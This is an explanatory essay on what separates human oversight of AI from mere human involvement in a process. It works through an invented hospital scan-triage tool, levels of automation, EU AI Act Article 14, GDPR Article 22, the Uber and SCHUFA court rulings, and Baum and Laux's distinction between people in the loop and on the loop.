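# Human oversight as a function distinct from having a human in the process

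## What it means to have a person in an automated process

Human oversight means that people monitor an automated system while it is in use and intervene when needed to reduce its risks. It has become a standard requirement for artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk, and Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). Almost every automated process involves people who feed it data, approve its output, repair it or answer for its results. These people do not necessarily oversee the system, and researchers and lawyers disagree about which of them, if any, do.

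### One tool and five people

The following example is invented. A hospital uses a software tool that reads head scans for bleeding. The tool reorders the queue of waiting scans by itself, so that suspected bleeds come first. It also drafts a report on each scan, and the draft takes effect only when a radiologist signs it. Five people surround the tool:

- The radiologist signs every report.
- The shift supervisor watches the queue live and can reorder it or switch the tool off.
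- The safety officer reviews missed bleeds every week and can suspend use of the tool.
- The engineer keeps the tool running and retrains it.
- The department head decided in advance at what threshold the tool flags a scan, and which patient groups it leaves out.

Each of them has some claim to be overseeing the tool. The radiologist has to sign every report before it goes out, but she may sign two hundred a day, and producing reports would be her job even without the tool. The supervisor can stop the tool within seconds but never sees a report. The safety officer learns of missed bleeds, though perhaps only after the patient has gone home. The engineer probably understands the tool best, but may think of it as something to keep accurate and online rather than as a danger to patients. The department head has influenced how every case is handled but has not watched any of them.

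Part of the difficulty is that the hospital has two decision processes. A decision process is the chain of steps, carried out by machines and people, that turns an input into an output that takes effect. One process produces signed reports and cannot do so without the radiologist. The other reorders the queue, and the radiologist has no part in it.

The same puzzle arises in real proposals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a tool that looks for haemorrhage in head scans. The paper puts the radiologists who use the tool in a "task layer", and puts a senior radiologist who audits decisions and safety officers who watch for declining performance in an "oversight layer". But its step-by-step account of oversight also includes a radiologist, who catches false alarms and overrides the tool. The paper reconciles the two by treating the entries as roles, several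 of which can be held by one person. "Overseer" is best understood in the same way, as the name of a role rather than a person. The radiologist certainly holds a decision-making role, whose task is to produce or authorise the output itself, and the engineer holds a maintenance role, whose task is to keep the system running or improve it. Holding either role does not determine whether a person also oversees.

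### The vocabulary of loops

People usually describe such jobs with the word "loop". In engineering this means a control loop, in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a target and acts, and the sensor picks up the effect. A pilot who holds an aircraft level by hand is part of one. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, described how the designer's problem had changed since the Second World War. Designers first concentrated on dials and controls, and later analysed human and machine together as coupled parts of one loop. Computers then became able to close the loop themselves, which left the person to set the starting conditions and make occasional adjustments.

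Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" have an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons. In that debate, the loop is the chain of steps that ends in an attack. A weapon that fires only when a person authorises the shot differs from one that fires unless a person calls it off, and the difference bears directly on whether the use of force is lawful.

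In machine learning, the loop can also be the process by which a model is trained. In a training method called active learning, the system repeatedly selects the examples about which it is least certain for a human annotator to label. Computer scientists call this annotator a human in the loop, though she may never see the model used on a real case. Baum and Laux compare her with a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation, whom the literature also calls a human in the loop. Many legal writers add to the confusion by reading Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in a way that equates oversight with having a human in the chain of decision.

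These usages conflict because each refers to a different process. A machine-learning researcher at the hospital might use "human in the loop" to mean whoever labels scans for the engineer to use in retraining. Someone from the weapons debate would mean the radiologist. A press officer could mean all five people. A patient who heard that the tool has a human in the loop would not know whether anyone was going to look at her scan.

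A narrower usage avoids most of this. A human in the loop is a person whose contribution the process needs to produce any effective output, which makes them a gate. A human on the loop stands outside a process that runs by default without them but can stop or change it, which makes them a switch. The radiologist is a gate for reports, and the supervisor is a switch for the queue. Both terms describe only the person's position relative to the process, so a radiologist who routinely approves drafts without judging them (rubber-stamping) is as much a gate as one who studies each scan.

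### Supervising a machine that does the work

Engineers studied what such people do long before the present interest in AI. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a person starts, monitors and adjusts a process that a computer otherwise controls. Sheridan and Hennessy compared the computer to "a knowledgeable human staff member" and found the arrangement in power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems. It was spreading fast, and *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) cited a count of 70 automated or computer-aided systems that the US Army alone had at the concept stage.

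Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, set out in order:

1. Plan: work out, before the machine starts, what task it should do and how.
2. Teach: give the computer that plan, by programming or configuring it.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic action for deviations and failures.
4. Intervene: step in when something requires it.
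5. Learn: use the experience to do better next time.

The boundaries between these functions are somewhat loose. In a text on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's website, Sheridan lists six functions, with "programming" in place of teaching and a separate function for diagnosing problems.

Sheridan's supervisor does all of this, whereas the hospital divides it among several people. The department head planned. The engineer does much of the teaching by retraining the tool. The shift supervisor monitors and intervenes while the queue is moving. The safety officer does the same at the end of the week, and also does most of the learning. The radiologist is harder to classify because she checks and corrects drafts, which looks like monitoring and intervening, but her signature also completes the task, and completing the task is not on the list.

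Supervision, in the tradition from which much of the thinking about oversight descends, always involved more than watching a screen. Baum and colleagues argue that as automation grows, supervision depends more on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterwards. Monitoring is the function people find hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and anomalies come to look familiar, and closer monitoring reduces the autonomy for which the machine was installed. This shift would make the department head and the safety officer more important to supervision. But performing one of the five functions does not necessarily make someone an overseer.

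### The levels of automation

Sheridan also helped to create the usual scale for how much a machine does by itself. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, it has ten levels:

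1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
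10. It decides and acts entirely by itself and ignores the human.

The hospital's tool drafts reports at level 5. It reorders the queue at about level 7, because it makes each change before the supervisor sees it on the screen. If the tool announced each change and waited thirty seconds for an objection, the reordering would be at level 6.

Baum and Laux single out the step from level 5 to level 6. On the scale, this step increases the machine's authority by the same amount as any other, but they argue that it changes the person's role in kind, from a gate that work must pass through to a switch that can stop it. If a radiologist falls asleep at level 5, every report waits, whereas at level 6 the reports still go out while the supervisor sleeps. Baum and Laux offer their distinction as a complement to the scale rather than a replacement, which seems right, since the scale still describes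 well how one machine and one operator divide work.

The scale of automation levels describes little beyond how an operator and a machine share a decision. It leaves out the safety officer, the engineer and the department head. A level also doesn't indicate whether the person who approves or vetoes has the training, time or information to do so sensibly. A hospital could move its tool from level 7 to level 5 and add to its radiologist's workload without any benefit.

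### What European law asks for

The AI Act addresses the person's abilities and divides the related duties between providers and deployers, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the hospital bought its tool, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that built the tool and put it into service under its own name would be both.

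Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page contains the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph refers in particular to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which Langer and colleagues list as including risk management, data governance, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity.

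Under paragraph 3 the measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider may build them into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 then names what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
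- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output in place of one's own search for information;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

A fifth paragraph adds a two-person check for certain biometric systems.

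It isn't clear that anyone at the hospital has all five abilities. The radiologist can interpret a draft and override it but has no stop button. The supervisor has the button but may be unable to read a scan. The Article refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so a hospital could plausibly argue that the abilities may be divided among a team. Point (b) mentions systems that supply recommendations for human decisions, so the drafters evidently had people like the radiologist in mind. However, the paragraph leaves open whether the person who makes the decision is also the overseer.

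Most of Article 14 concerns what a system must make possible. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act describes. The safety officer's weekly review looks like a way of meeting the monitoring duty, which falls on the hospital as an organisation.

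The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, dated 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), distinguish human involvement from human oversight. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, and oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems. On that reading, the hospital could not avoid the high-risk rules by pointing to the radiologist's signature.

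None of these duties binds the hospital yet. After the EU's legislators reached agreement in May 2026, Taylor Wessing, another law firm, concluded that AI-enabled medical devices come under the high-risk rules. But the agreement postponed the requirements for medical technologies to 2 August 2028, according to the trade association MedTech Europe.

### Four answers

The law lists abilities and leaves the hospital to work out who needs them. Four views of oversight would guide the hospital differently. On the first, the safeguard is a person who takes part in each decision, so the radiologist is the natural overseer. The second treats oversight as a corrective role outside the decision. The overseer must be prepared for the role, placed to monitor, consciously monitoring and able to intervene, which points to the shift supervisor. The third puts less weight on people's position in the process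 than on what they know, can do and intend, so any of the five might qualify or fail to. The fourth holds that oversight belongs to institutions, which must establish whether the hospital should be using the tool at all and whether the people around it can do what the hospital expects of them.

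## The view that a person who takes part in each decision is the safeguard

Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital's tool offers an update that sends out each draft report after ten minutes unless a radiologist objects. Someone who holds the first view would refuse it, because on that view the radiologist's agreement is what protects the patient.

### The case for a required approval

The argument starts from what happens when people do nothing. If every draft needs the radiologist's signature and the radiologist is ill or overworked, drafts pile up and somebody soon complains. After the update, drafts would go out on time even if no one had read them, and nobody would have reason to notice. A switch protects patients only if somebody uses it, which takes a person who is watching, spots the error in time and is willing to interrupt a process that colleagues depend on.

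Required approval also means that a person judges every case. A supervisor with a dashboard tends to look at whatever seems unusual, but a scan with a missed bleed looks like any normal scan until someone opens the image. And the signature makes someone accountable for the report. If a wrong report harms a patient, the hospital knows who approved it, and that person can't say the tool sent it out while they were busy.

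The value of taking no action until someone approves depends on the decision. If a company must approve each proposal to block a driver's account, delay protects the driver's income. But a loan applicant gains nothing when her application stalls, and a report awaiting a signature can harm a patient with a bleed as badly as a wrong report. The case for requiring approval is therefore strongest where the output imposes something on a person and waiting does little harm.

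Catching errors is only one reason to put a person there. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles that a person in an automated decision may play. Correcting the system's mistakes is one of them. The others are:

- resilience: acting as a backup, or shutting the system down, when it fails;
- justification: giving reasons that make the decision legitimate;
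- dignity: sparing people the experience of being judged by a machine alone;
- accountability: bearing liability or blame;
- standing in: serving as proof that somebody has attended to human values;
- friction: slowing the process down;
- "warm body": keeping a job for a human being;
- interface: helping people to deal with the system.

This list makes the view harder to refute, because a person can succeed in some of these roles while being poor at finding errors. A bank employee who hears an applicant out has treated her with some respect, even if the bank still rejects her application. A company whose staff must approve each account block can't block ten thousand drivers in a minute. Accountability is a more mixed benefit, since a radiologist who signs two hundred reports a day may take the blame for mistakes she had little chance of catching. The roles also benefit different people. A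 hospital that keeps the radiologist to preserve dignity or jobs can't assume that she also makes the reports safer.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known legal expression of this view is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recital to the regulation gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

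The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted the Article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The Article applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has effects of the kind described. The Court read the Article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can infringe it even if nobody complains. The Article allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

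The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention in *What are the ADM safeguards?*, where "ADM" stands for automated decision-making. Human involvement happens while the decision is being made, and if it is meaningful, the rules on solely automated decisions do not apply. Human intervention is a remedy after an automated decision, when someone asks for a person to review it.

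A company can thus escape several duties at once by putting a person into the process. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on three Amsterdam appeal rulings about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, Metikoš (2023) criticised the court for limiting the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Under that limit, a driver loses the right once a human takes a meaningful part, even if the algorithm's contribution was crucial. Metikoš preferred the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request although the decision was not fully automated. The Amsterdam reading gives a company that does not want to explain its algorithm a motive to add a reviewer for appearances.

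### From presence to meaningful involvement

European data protection authorities anticipated this. Under their joint guidelines, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a controller (the organisation that determines why and how personal data are used) cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", a phrase the Dutch authority repeated in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The Spanish authority sets out the guidelines' conditions in the AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone who has the "authority and competence to change the decision" and considers all the relevant data. When assessing the risks of the processing, the controller should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

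The Uber litigation shows how much these conditions matter. Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software used dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud, and staff in a risk team then reviewed the signals. According to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber told the court of first instance that its specialists investigated each signal and that two of them had to agree before an account was closed. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

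On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite result for three of the four drivers. Under Uber's protocols, reviewers were supposed to consider facts beyond the software's findings, according to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati. But Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced these particular decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the Kraków team had spoken to after a first warning and before deciding whether to close their accounts, according to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers, according to his chambers.

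The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened. His case differed from the other drivers' cases because there was evidence that someone had gathered information the software did not have. An interview can also be a formality, but it gives a court something to examine, which two recorded approvals do not.

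Eight months later, in the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU dealt with a different use of a formal decision-maker. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA told OQ her score but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

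The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, companies could get around Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. OQ would then have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and her bank couldn't explain a score it had not calculated. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

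This weakens any claim that a person at the end of the process is enough. If the score has already determined the outcome, the bank employee who signs the refusal may come too late to be a safeguard. However, the Court did not define meaningful involvement or examine how bank employees reached their decisions. Frequent agreement with the score also does not prove that people are rubber-stamping, because a careful loan officer would agree with a very accurate score nearly every time.

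The United Kingdom has since written "meaningful" into legislation. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, according to the ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* Under the new Article 22A of the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Under the Act, anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the regulator's guidance as requiring that the person have real authority over the decision, understand what the automated output is based on, and be able to dispute or overrule it, so a token check is not enough.

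The Dutch authority followed with guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond what the algorithm supplies.

A complete lack of human involvement still matters, though. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated account deactivations. The CNIL, the French authority that had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, describes the findings in *Automated decisions* (2026). The findings cover temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had intervened in these decisions, so it did not have to decide whether a review was good enough.

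Uber disputes this and will appeal the fine, which it calls disproportionate, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters). Uber maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. Even if the authority wins, the case will do little to clarify the line between real and token review.

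### What "meaningful" adds

The standard objection to required approval is that an organisation can meet the requirement without gaining any protection. A hospital radiologist who signs two hundred reports in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. She could stop reading them and still sign every one. Someone can likewise approve an AI agent's permission requests without reading them. Baum and Laux criticise the wording of Article 22 because a perfunctory approval step can satisfy it.

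More effort doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) in which algorithmic risk assessments changed people's decisions, in some cases making those decisions less accurate or less fair. A person can think hard about every case and still do worse because of the machine's advice, which counts against the assumption that having a person judge each case always improves the decision.

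Those who favour required approval reply that a person who rubber-stamps a decision has not taken part in it. On the guidelines' reading of Article 22, the company has then broken the rule, as Uber discovered on appeal. They argue that the hospital should give the radiologist fewer reports, more time and better information, rather than let reports go out without her. The supervisor's attention can lapse too, and her lapse leaves even less trace because the process normally requires her to do nothing.

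The reply is good but incomplete. It leaves a problem of proof, because a log of approvals looks the same whether or not the reviewer thought about each case. The Amsterdam court addressed this by expecting Uber to show what its reviewers had contributed. A hospital in the same position would want evidence of how often its radiologists changed a draft, what else they consulted and how long they took. This evidence would not establish whether a radiologist had thought about a particular case, but it would make a false claim of careful review harder to sustain.

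The reply also changes the view it defends, from requiring somebody's approval to requiring approval by someone with authority, competence, relevant information and a real possibility of saying no. These conditions closely resemble the AI Act's expectations of overseers, who must understand a system's limits, interpret its output and be able to override it. The guidelines use the word "oversight" for the human contribution to a decision, and an ICO post on AI says that the conditions for meaningful human intervention are similar to those for human oversight of systems that are not solely automated. The word "meaningful" may therefore have brought in the requirements of a different function, oversight.

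To make decisions well, a person needs authority, competence and the relevant facts. A judge who sees a statistical estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending needs all three to pass sentence, and she would need them even if the estimate came from a human expert. Including these conditions of good judgment in data protection law doesn't make the judge an overseer of the software.

The guidelines' conditions for "meaningful" involvement concern one person and one decision, and do not require attention to the system. A radiologist could meet them on every scan and correct each faulty draft without realising that the tool had been missing bleeds in elderly patients since its last update. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, refers to detecting anomalies and halting the system, neither of which she needs to do to decide a case properly. Meaningful involvement can therefore protect each patient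 whose report she reads, which is most of what Article 22 is for, but it offers much less protection against faults that become visible only across many cases.

### The verdict on the five people

On this view, the radiologist is the safeguard for the reports, provided that she judges each draft and can reject it. She signs two hundred reports a day, which makes it doubtful that she meets this condition. The hospital would first have to find out how many reports she can properly assess, then slow the process to that rate or hire more radiologists.

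On this view, the queue has no human safeguard, because the tool reorders it before the shift supervisor sees the change. The consistent remedy would be to require her approval for each change, but that could delay the scans the tool is meant to bring forward. Article 22 could also apply to the reordering if moving a scan down the queue affects a patient significantly enough. Because the tool uses health data, the hospital would then need the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

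The safety officer acts too late, because the reports she reviews have already taken effect. She could carry out the human intervention that the GDPR requires if a patient contested a solely automated decision, but she does not do her weekly review in response to a patient's request. The engineer takes no part in individual decisions. The department head has influenced all of them, but choosing a threshold for thousands of scans is not the same as judging one. A patient whose scan fell just below the threshold could fairly complain that nobody had considered her case.

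## The view that oversight is a corrective role outside the decision

Baum and Laux (2026) think a person can oversee a process only from outside it. This is almost the reverse of the view that taking part is what protects patients, which would count against the shift supervisor because she takes no part in reordering the queue. Baum and Laux build their view from three definitions. Two describe where a person stands in relation to a process, and the third adds what that person needs to be an overseer.

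### Gates and switches

Their first definition covers the gate, or person in the loop, whose contribution they call constitutive because the process cannot generate an output without it. The second covers the switch, or person on the loop, whose contribution is corrective. It comes from outside the default chain, the series of steps that runs when nobody intervenes, and can prevent, modify or override what the chain produces.

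In simple notation, let O be an output that takes effect, *c* the contribution the process waits for, and *i* an intervention:

- In the loop: without *c*, no O.
- On the loop: without *i*, O. With *i*, either no O or a different output, O′.

The supervisor differs from the radiologist in being outside the chain. The difference isn't power, since both can alter what happens to a patient, or location, since the supervisor could do her job from another city. But being outside the chain is not enough to put someone on the loop. A cleaner working next to the supervisor's screen is also outside the chain, but cannot change the queue.

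The break between levels 5 and 6 on the scale of automation follows from these definitions, because a level 5 system acts only if the person approves, while a level 6 system acts unless the person objects in time. The person at level 6 is a switch however long the veto period is, though someone with an hour to object is far more useful than someone with ten seconds. The manufacturer's ten-minute update would turn the radiologist from a gate into a switch without changing her screen, her training or the drafts.

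An article on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety website, put the decision aids then reaching air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5 of automation, where nothing is carried out until the controller chooses or approves it. From level 6 to level 9, a person can still step in to stop the system, but at level 10 this is no longer possible.

The default also depends on how people work with the machine. Suppose the hospital's radiologists start waiting for the supervisor's approval before they open the next scan. The software still reorders the queue by itself, but no new order takes effect without her, so she has become a gate. An organisation has to look at working habits as well as software settings to know who is a gate and who is a switch.

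### What an intervention changes

The supervisor sees that the tool has sent an unconscious patient's scan to the bottom of the queue, and she moves it to the top. She is still on the loop, even though the new order would not exist without her. If correcting the tool made her a necessary part of the process, and therefore in the loop, nobody could stay on the loop after intervening.

Separating the process from its individual outputs solves the problem. The supervisor was necessary for that particular order of the queue, but the queue would have had an order without her, and the next change will go ahead whether or not she is at her desk. The first definition concerns every run of the process, whereas her intervention made one output depend on her. Even if she had to correct nine changes in ten, which would make the tool a bad one, the queue would still move without her.

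On most days she will change very little. Suppose she watches 400 changes in a shift and lets them all stand. No patient's place in the queue is different because of her, but she protected all 400 patients because she would have reversed a dangerous change. This is true only if she was watching and could have recognised one. If she had slept through the shift, the queue and the log would have been the same.

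This makes the value of the role hard to see, even for the person who holds it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) notes that overseers may feel useless when a highly accurate system leaves them little to contribute.

### What turns a switch into an overseer

The second definition is easy to meet. Anyone who can unplug the hospital's server is on the loop for the queue, including a visitor who doesn't know what the server does. Baum and Laux therefore treat their first two definitions as purely descriptive and add a third that sets a standard. A person is a human overseer of a process if and only if they are systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor its operation and intervene where necessary, in order to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates.

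Baum and Laux add that people are overseers because they meet these conditions, not because of a job title or a line in a compliance document. Their definition is deliberately minimal. It resembles the philosophical idea of "meaningful human control", which ties control to whether a system responds to human reasons, but it does not commit them to any theory of moral responsibility.

The easiest way to see what each element of the definition adds is to take it away and leave the others in place.

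Systematic preparation means teaching the person in advance how the system tends to fail, what a dangerous output looks like and what to do about one. Suppose the supervisor is ill and the hospital puts a receptionist at her desk. He has the live screen and the off switch, watches closely and wants to protect patients. But when the tool moves a scan down the queue, he can't tell whether it has made a mistake. He will probably leave dangerous changes alone, or switch the tool off at the first thing that looks odd.

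The word "systematically" also excludes corrections made by chance. A neurologist who happens to walk past, notices a mistake and switches off the tool has helped the patient greatly, but the hospital can't rely on her being there next time.

Preparation can wear off too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people keep the competence to oversee through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A supervisor who used to order the queue herself will be well prepared when the tool arrives, but perhaps much less so three years later. Baum and Laux do not specify how much preparation is enough or how often an organisation should renew it.

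To monitor a tool, a person must receive the right information while it is still useful. If the trained supervisor in the earlier example had a screen that showed only the number of scans waiting, she would still be alert, competent and able to stop the tool, but she would have no way of noticing that it had moved the wrong scan. She could act if a colleague phoned her, but she would be relying on someone else to notice the error.

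More data might not help the supervisor. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person who monitors an AI agent over a long task needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. If her screen flagged every large change in the queue, she would see many harmless changes and could still miss a bleed that the tool had left in the middle of the queue.

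Conscious monitoring seems to have been the main thing missing when a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in the United States in 2018. The car had an operator who could have overseen it and was supposed to take over when necessary. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had driven itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to grow complacent and stop supervising it. The car alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

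Baum and Laux's definition requires the person to be in a position to monitor consciously, and a trained operator who is daydreaming arguably still is. On a stricter reading, the person must actually be monitoring. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) imagine the job of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles when so little happens that a normal person can't help drifting off. Nobody in that job is in a position to monitor consciously, so the job doesn't meet the definition on either reading. The readings differ only over someone who could reasonably have paid attention and didn't. Lehle and Kaesmayr object more generally that locating human authority in an operator's vigilance is by itself "structurally insufficient".

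To intervene, a person needs to be able to take an action that makes a real difference. Sterz and colleagues point out that a mere observer can only watch a risk turn into harm. They also describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace where the person's actions are ignored by default. Which actions are enough depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the person can override its recommendation and report problems to the provider.

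A less obvious example comes from a statistics course at a German university, where an AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Faas and colleagues, a group that includes Baum, followed eight tutors on the course for three months. The tutors read logs of the conversations, looked for undesirable behaviour by the assistant, and had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. Faas and colleagues classify this as a delayed form of being on the loop. But the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students, so the feedback led to only one update of the assistant. And because the logs were anonymised, a tutor who found a wrong explanation could not go back to the student who had received it.

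The tutors disliked not being able to see any effect of their work. The researchers' changes to the interface helped the tutors choose conversations and share examples with each other, but they remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues concluded that when interventions do not reach the system or the people it affects, the fault lies in the oversight rather than the interface. Under Baum and Laux's third definition, the tutors were informed reporters for most of the term and could hardly have been overseers. "On the loop" therefore seems too generous for that period, since it also requires the ability to change an output.

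The remaining element is the purpose of reducing the risks that the AI creates. Suppose the hospital judges the supervisor by how many scans it completes in an hour. She has the training, the right screen and the off switch, she watches all day, and she reorders the queue whenever scans pile up. But she doesn't look for changes that put a sick patient at risk, because that isn't her job, so she is managing production, perhaps very well, rather than overseeing the AI.

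The reduction in risk must also be substantial. A supervisor who could reverse only one change per shift would have the right purpose and some ability to intervene, but would make almost no difference. Baum and Laux acknowledge that it is hard to say how much reduction is enough. Nobody has a clear standard for "safe enough", and the effect of oversight depends on the technology, the person and the setting together. Their definition therefore excludes clear failures better than it settles borderline cases.

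### The criticism of Article 22

This standard explains why Baum and Laux prefer Article 14 of the AI Act to Article 22 of the GDPR. They read the wording of Article 22 as requiring a gate, and Article 14's call for effective oversight as requiring a switch and someone ready and able to use it. They conclude that a well-implemented switch may protect people better than the gate Article 22 seems to require.

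That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on an uneven comparison between a careful person who can stop the system and a careless one who must approve its decisions. If both are careful, required approval may well protect better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest but slowest form. In-the-loop control degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume of work rises, while on-the-loop control depends on vigilance, which fades. The work recommends combining the two, with general on-the-loop monitoring and required approval for decisions above a certain value or affecting vulnerable people. For AI agents that take many actions during a long task, it describes approving every action as impossible.

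Baum and Laux also limit their criticism to the wording of Article 22, which regulators and judges have interpreted more strictly.

Article 14 fits their view less well than they suggest. Its fifth paragraph, in the text published by the European Commission, covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person's face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Where it does apply, human confirmation is a required step in the decision.

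Yet the paragraph requires the oversight measures to ensure this double check. Baum and Laux could reply that the words "in addition" mark the check as an extra safeguard alongside oversight. The simpler reading is that the drafters thought oversight could include a required approval.

### Two approvers, and a tool that asks for help

The definitions have trouble with some ordinary arrangements. Suppose two radiologists are on duty and either may sign any draft. If one goes home, the other signs everything and the reports still go out. Only one of them is needed, so neither is in the loop if the first definition applies to individuals. But they are plainly not outside the process, because it stops if both go home.

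The definition works if it applies to roles. A role is in the loop when the process produces no output unless someone in that role acts. The signing role is therefore in the loop however many radiologists share it. This reading fits Baum and Laux's insistence on separating roles when one person holds several. It also explains the rule on biometric identification, which requires two confirmations but not from any particular pair of people.

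However, some parts of the third definition cannot belong to the role alone. A hospital can design a role with a good screen and a working stop button, but only the people who fill it can be well trained or alert. If two supervisors share the queue, each may assume that the other is watching, leaving no one monitoring it.

The second difficulty concerns systems that refer only some cases to a person. Suppose a new version of the tool sends out 95% of its reports by itself and refers the 5% it classifies as unclear to the radiologist. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique that divides cases in a similar way. The machine proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, that answer is used, and if it contains several, a person chooses. For certain tasks, the person and machine together are more accurate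 when the person can choose only from the proposed set.

Neither definition fits the radiologist in this arrangement. She isn't in the loop, because most reports go out without her. She isn't on the loop either, because a referred case waits for her by default, and dealing with it is not an intervention.

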